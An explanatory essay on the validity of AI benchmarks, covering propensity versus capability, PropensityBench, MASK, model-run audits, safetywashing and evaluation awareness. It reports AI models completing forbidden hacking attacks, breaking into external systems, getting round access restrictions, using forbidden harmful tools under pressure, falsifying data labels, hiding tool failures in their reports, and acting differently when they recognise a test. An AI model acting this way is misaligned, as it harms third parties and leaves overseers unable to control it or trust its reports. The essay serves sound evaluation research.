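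Designers also often chose items because they were easy to obtain, which is called convenience sampling. It was the only method for 12.3% of the benchmarks, and another 27.0% used it with other methods. (Elsewhere, the review gives 27.0% as the total share using convenience sampling.) Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple because calculators aren't allowed. A model's score may therefore not show how well it handles similar problems with larger numbers.

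These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences, and it can't show whether practice has improved since 2024.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define what they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose items that represent the whole task. If they reuse old questions, they should explain the limitations. They should also check whether the test questions appeared in the models' training data, use statistics when comparing models, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is named for.

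Bean and colleagues apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its designers defined the task clearly, wrote new problems and compared models over several runs, but they didn't analyse the errors. Later models did much worse on new problems of the same kind, which suggests that they had been trained on some of the originals. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics. They are more cautious about using its scores as evidence of logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading and arithmetic.

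### What would make a test valid?

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what validity is, and their accounts require different evidence. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three of these accounts.

Denny Borsboom defends the causal account, under which a test is valid only if the trait exists and differences in the trait cause differences in the scores. To validate an agreeableness questionnaire, a researcher might have to find whatever corresponds to agreeableness inside a model, change it, and show that this changes the answers. Meyer and colleagues' results would count heavily against current questionnaires, because most of the differences between models came from response bias.

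Freiesleben thinks this account is too demanding for AI research at present. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow things, such as a particular landmark or simple addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. A strict follower of the causal account might conclude that we should stop talking about measuring models' capabilities. Freiesleben considers that too restrictive, because talking about capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

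In the inferential account, from Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane, validity depends on the conclusions people draw from a score. A developer would have to state the intended conclusion, support every step from the answers to that conclusion, and consider the consequences of acting on it. A questionnaire could therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. For example, stable profiles might help someone recognise which model they are using, even though they are a poor guide to sycophancy.

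Freiesleben objects that this account does little to help researchers decide what a complex trait such as reasoning is. He prefers the nomological account, in which Cronbach and Meehl's network of relations gives a trait its meaning. Researchers would define the network before writing any questions. For reasoning, they might predict that scores will rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. They would then build tests for narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence, combine them into a reasoning score, and compare the results with the predictions.

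Borsboom replies that correlations can't establish validity, however large they are. Freiesleben accepts that they don't prove a causal connection, but argues that a real trait should at least produce the expected correlations. A test that fails to show these correlations has a problem on either account.

If reasoning and working memory turn out to be unrelated in models, the tests may be bad or the network of expected relations between traits may be wrong, and it is hard to tell which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. He would also start with a network from human psychology, so that words like "reasoning" keep their usual meaning, and revise it if necessary. But Hou and colleagues found that human categories barely helped predict models' scores, so the network may need revising early. If designers kept adjusting their tests until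 models showed the human pattern, they could hide a real difference between models and people.

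## Do safety tests show how a model will behave in use?

Developers use safety tests to decide whether to release a model and what to let it do, so the tests have to predict how the model will act outside them. How often a model causes a particular harm depends on how often it tries and how often it succeeds when it does:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

The first factor is a propensity, while the second depends on the model's capability and the defences it meets. Suppose model A attempts a forbidden action in 40% of tasks and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, while model B attempts it in 5% of tasks and succeeds in 80% of attempts. Both cause harm in 4% of tasks, so a test that counts only completed harm would give them the same score. The table shows how three changes would affect that 4%.

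| Change | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training cuts attempts to 2% of tasks | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Better defences cut success to 5% of attempts | 2% | 0.25% |
| Every attempt succeeds | 40% | 5% |

Model A benefits more from training and model B from defences. Model A is also more worrying if circumstances change, because a more skilful successor with the same tendencies, or a customer with poor security, could push its rate towards 40%. Model B's rate can't pass 5% unless the model starts trying more often.

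The European Union's code of practice requires providers to consider a model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities. A provider that had tested only capabilities would know nothing about the model's propensities.

### The same two models in different tests

In September 2026, AISI published results from difficult simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be available by accident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and the models could not reach any real systems.

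These are rates of completed attacks, so each depends on how often the model tried and how often its attempts succeeded. If both models had tried in 40% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%. If both had succeeded in 80% of their attempts, Astra would have tried in 36.5% of runs and Sol in 8%. AISI also found unsanctioned attack activity more often in Astra than in the older models, so greater skill probably isn't the whole explanation.

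The completion rate also leaves out what the models did before they acted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes earlier results from AISI, reports that Astra often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies (27%). Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A person who answered Astra's requests might prevent many of its attacks, which a reader couldn't tell from the 29.2% completion rate alone.

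Clearer instructions greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour. In AISI's earlier results, Astra showed it in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% rate is well below the later 29.2%, so the figures depend heavily on the version of the test.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round, as does one by Apollo Research.

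| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted service outside the assigned task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in realistic office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an out-of-scope attack in a simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

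Part of the disagreement may come from what the testers counted. OpenAI's test with the planted service counts substantial attempts, whereas AISI's figure counts completed attacks, which makes a model that is worse at hacking look safer. The situations also differ. OpenAI wrote its test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It didn't train Astra on planted services, but the training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The effects of that training may have carried over better to a service right beside the assigned task than to software elsewhere on the internet. Scoring attempts and completions separately in both tests would help to explain the disagreement.

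OpenAI warns that the zero result in its test covers only two planted services and doesn't establish that Astra will respect every limit. Even within a single test, if a model never misbehaves in n independent runs, we can say with 95% confidence only that its true rate of misbehavior is below about 3/n. After 500 clean runs, the rate could still be 0.6%, or 6,000 cases in a million tasks.

### Willingness under pressure

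*PropensityBench* measures the first factor alone by using simulated tools, so that every attempt succeeds. Each of its 979 scenarios gives an agent a job in one of four areas: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes copying itself and acquiring resources. The agent has a safe tool and a harmful one. Its instructions state that either will do the job, but they forbid the harmful tool by name and describe the damage it would cause.

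The safe tool then returns an error every time. The agent learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool, which the agent can't fix. It has to keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool.

If the model does not use the harmful tool, it receives up to 12 messages that apply increasing pressure, from increasingly senior people. Each scenario runs six times, each time with a different kind of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own operation, offers of power, or weaker oversight. The last kind is labelled "evaluation awareness", but it refers to how closely the agent is monitored, not whether the model detects that it is being tested. A model's score is the share of runs in which it uses the harmful tool at any point.

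The researchers tested 12 models, and newer ones have since overtaken all of them. The last column gives the results when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name but the same function and warnings.

| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Up to full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
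| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash used the harmful tool at almost the same rate without pressure, but under pressure Gemini used it about six times as often as Claude. A test without pressure would have missed this difference. It is also worrying that o4-mini's score nearly quadrupled when the alarming words were removed from the tool's name, although the warning was still there. This suggests that o4-mini had been reacting more to those words than to the consequences of using the tool.

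When asked whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the results. As with the personality questionnaires, the models' statements about themselves were a poor guide to their behavior.

The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% probably overstates the effect of pressure, though, because models also had many more chances to fail by the end of the test. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of using the harmful tool at the start and after each of the 12 messages, however strongly the message is worded. Its score without pressure would be 5%, and its final score would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. Pressure clearly plays some part, since several models made most of their harmful calls right after a message and many mentioned the pressure in their explanations. Sending another group of agents 12 neutral reminders would show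 how much of the rise comes from repetition.

The design doesn't fully separate willingness from ability either. An agent has to collect the right information with other tools before it can use the safe tool, while the harmful one needs no information. A weak agent might choose the harmful tool partly because it is easier to use.

Scores also varied between the four areas. o4-mini used the harmful tool in 4.3% of biosecurity runs but 31.3% of cybersecurity runs. A single average would hide this difference, much as an overall CheatBench score hides which kinds of work a model cheats on.

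### Scoring honesty apart from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests meant to measure honesty measure accuracy instead. MASK separates the two by comparing a model's answer when asked neutrally with its answer under pressure.

Suppose a prompt gives each of three models the role of press officer at a travel firm whose brochure calls Sydney the capital of Australia. A customer asks whether the brochure is right.

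| Model | Capital, when asked neutrally | Capital, when asked as press officer | Belief | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Canberra | Sydney | Accurate | Dishonest |
| D | Sydney | Sydney | Inaccurate | Honest |
| E | Canberra | Canberra | Accurate | Honest |

A test with only the neutral question would give C and E the same score, and a test with only the press officer's answer would give C and D the same score. An evaluator needs both answers to see that C is the only one that lied. D needs better information, while C needs different training or a different prompt.

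Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most leading models did well on existing tests of truthfulness, yet they often lied under pressure. Some fairly simple methods improved honesty, including one that adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers.

MASK has more than 1,500 examples, and its categories don't all test the same thing. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a study that uses the benchmark, lists six. In some, the model has to contradict a well-known fact or stand by a falsehood it has already told. In others, it has to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation on request. In the remaining category, the prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something different, so testers don't need to ask about its beliefs first.

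A model that writes disinformation for a user who asked for it shows a willingness to help with a harmful request. The text may later deceive others, but the model isn't deceiving the person who asked, so this is a different propensity from lying to the user. Someone who wants to know whether an assistant will mislead its own user should therefore look at the categories separately.

OpenAI's tests of Astra come closer to that situation. In one, the model gets a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool isn't working, and OpenAI counts how often the final answer fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, OpenAI found that Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. Nobody has to tell the model to lie in this test, because leaving out the problem makes its work look more complete.

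### Audits that models carry out

Writing realistic scenarios and reading thousands of transcripts takes people a long time, so developers increasingly use language models for both. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses one model as an auditor and another as a judge. A researcher describes a situation to explore, and the auditor plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model calls. The judge reads the conversation and rates it for behaviours such as deception. Bloom, also from Anthropic, starts with a single behaviour, generates many situations that might bring it out, and measures how often it appears.

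An open-ended audit with Petri can turn up conduct that nobody thought to test for, but because the auditor adapts to each model, two models may face very different conversations. Bloom's narrower question makes rates easier to compare. With both tools, a model creates situations meant to provoke the behaviour, so the measured rate will usually be higher than the rate in ordinary use.

The results depend on how accurately the judge rates transcripts. Researchers usually check a judge by having people rate some of the same transcripts, as Gabor and colleagues did for cheating. If the judge's ratings correlate highly with people's, it puts transcripts in roughly the right order, but it might still be too strict or too lenient. For example, a judge that rated every transcript two points higher than people did would correlate perfectly with them but flag far too many transcripts.

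False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for serious misbehaviour, meaning behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to.

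If the monitor wrongly flagged one in 2,000 harmless endings, it would produce about 27 false flags for each model, leaving true counts of about 7 and 46. Astra would still do better, by a proportionally wider margin, but most of its flags would be false alarms. The monitor's highest severity level is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reports that the monitor has only ever assigned this level by mistake or in artificial cases written to test it.

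OpenAI also checked how realistic the simulation was. It showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of transcripts, one real and one with an ending simulated by Astra, and asked which was real. Sol picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, so the simulation was fairly convincing, at least to Sol.

Starting from real tasks also gives a better estimate of how often misconduct would happen in practice. At a flag rate of 0.063%, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags, while a test of 500 tasks would most likely produce none. But the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and the company cautions that outside customers may use the model differently. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol, although its total was lower.

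### Safety scores that rise with capability

A developer can report a better safety score without making the model behave more safely. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and the amount of computation used in training. The danger is that developers may present an improvement in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

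Suppose that, among earlier models, each extra ten points on a capability index came with eight more points on a safety test. A new model gains ten index points, and its safety score rises from 60 to 68. That rise matches the trend, so it gives no sign that the developer's safety work had any effect. A score of 75 would be seven points above the trend, which might be a sign that it did.

The first eight points still matter, because an agent that understands its instructions better may delete fewer files by accident. Safety training could also explain the correlation, since developers have given newer models more of it while making them more capable. To separate the two, researchers can compare versions of one model with and without that training.

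Later work suggests that the link between capability and safety scores depends on what the test measures. Multiple-choice questions with correct answers can favour more capable models whatever the subject, as Desai and colleagues' results for BBQ suggest. The link is weaker in tests that record what a model does when it could act badly. MASK did not find that larger models were more honest, and AISI found no clear link between capability and attempts to cheat.

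*PropensityBench* reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between its results and a popular ranking of general ability, and concludes that the two are largely unrelated. It says in one place that ability is correlated with harmful choices, and in another that it is correlated with safe ones. The direction hardly matters with 12 models, because a correlation of 0.10 then has a 95% interval from about −0.50 to 0.64, which rules out a very close relationship but not a moderate one in either direction.

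A weak correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety test is good, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability. The test still needs other evidence of construct validity, such as agreement with different tests of the same propensity.

### A warning from research on apes

Safety researchers are especially interested in whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals the developer didn't intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that the earlier researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They warn that research on scheming could repeat these mistakes.

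In a famous example from the ape studies, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed about the water and then about the bird. Researchers can't tell which from one striking observation, however many people retell it. They would need to know how often she combined signs and how many of the combinations made no sense.

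The same questions apply to a transcript in which a model appears to plot against its developer. How many times did the researchers run the test, and what happened in the other runs? Would the model have done the same if the prompt hadn't mentioned a threat to replace it? Could a simpler explanation than plotting account for what the model wrote and did?

These questions are less of a problem for some recent tests. In Apollo Research's study of falsified labels, Astra worked on a simulated project about the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare. If the false labels had been random slips, we would expect them in about 34 of the second group of runs. They evidently depended on what the prompt said about the consequences. This comparison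 is much stronger evidence than a single alarming transcript.

However, the control doesn't establish that Astra had a hidden goal. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated its false claims to a person or failed to correct them. This looks more like concealment, but it also has several possible explanations. OpenAI gives a more mundane explanation for most misconduct in its coding tasks, which is that its models are too eager to finish and treat an action as allowed unless someone has clearly forbidden it.

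The right remedy depends on why an agent damaged a company's systems, though one could fairly reply to Summerfield and colleagues that the damage is the same whatever the motive. Clearer limits should help with an overeager agent, as they did in AISI's simulation, but an agent that was hiding a goal might obey them only while it expected someone to check.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may recognise that it is in a test, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change its behaviour. Its test results can then be a poor guide to how it will behave in use, just as speed camera records are a poor guide to how fast someone drives if they slow down only for cameras.

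The simplest way to measure whether a model suspects a test is to search its written reasoning for signs of suspicion. On the tasks from OpenAI's staff, OpenAI found such signs in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. The signs were much more common in Apollo Research's purpose-built scenarios. They appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, and in 27.7% of GPT-5.5's samples at the high setting.

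Apollo had only three days for its tests and, given the amount of evaluation awareness, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. The same applies to the 0.17% of runs with falsified labels. The problem seems to be growing. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

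The effect on a test result is easy to calculate if we know how often a model recognises the test:

observed rate = r × (rate when aware) + (1 − r) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises the test in 50% of runs, it misbehaves in 2% of the rest. If it recognises the test in 90% of runs, it misbehaves in 10% of the rest. If it recognises every test, the results can't be used to tell how it acts when it believes the situation is real.

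Nobody knows r exactly, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model, which is from 2025, wrote that it suspected a test about 13% of the time. Researchers at Anthropic also looked for signs of unwritten recognition and found internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content, which had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed activity of this kind, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more.

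That experiment is better evidence than a count of remarks because it changes the suspected cause and shows the effect. Even when its awareness of being tested was suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic doubts that the model was trying to fool anyone and suggests that recognising a test may simply make its ethical principles more prominent. But a developer can't count on the same conduct in situations that don't look like tests.

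Another approach is to leave out the runs in which a model says it suspects a test. When OpenAI did this, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. Those runs therefore don't explain Astra's advantage on those tasks, although unspoken awareness of being tested might.

More realistic tests aim to make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. AISI has extended Petri with a tool that simulates the environments in which people use models. OpenAI's reuse of its employees' tasks serves the same purpose. The gap between its 9.6% awareness rate and Apollo's 41.1% suggests that models are less suspicious of familiar, ordinary work, though the two teams measured awareness differently.

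Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has good reason to think the targets are fake, the 29.2% overstates the danger to real targets. AISI treats this as the main limitation of its results.

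A model that treats a real system as a test can do real damage. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted outside their limits. AISI had such an incident during a routine cyber evaluation, where it found that agents had gone beyond what the test allowed in 10 of 122 runs. The agents directed some of their actions at real people and organisations.

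AISI modelled its simulation on incidents like these, so its results are direct evidence about whether a new model will repeat a known failure. They are much weaker evidence about failures that no earlier model has shown. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers how to find those failures in advance to be a question that is still urgent and open.
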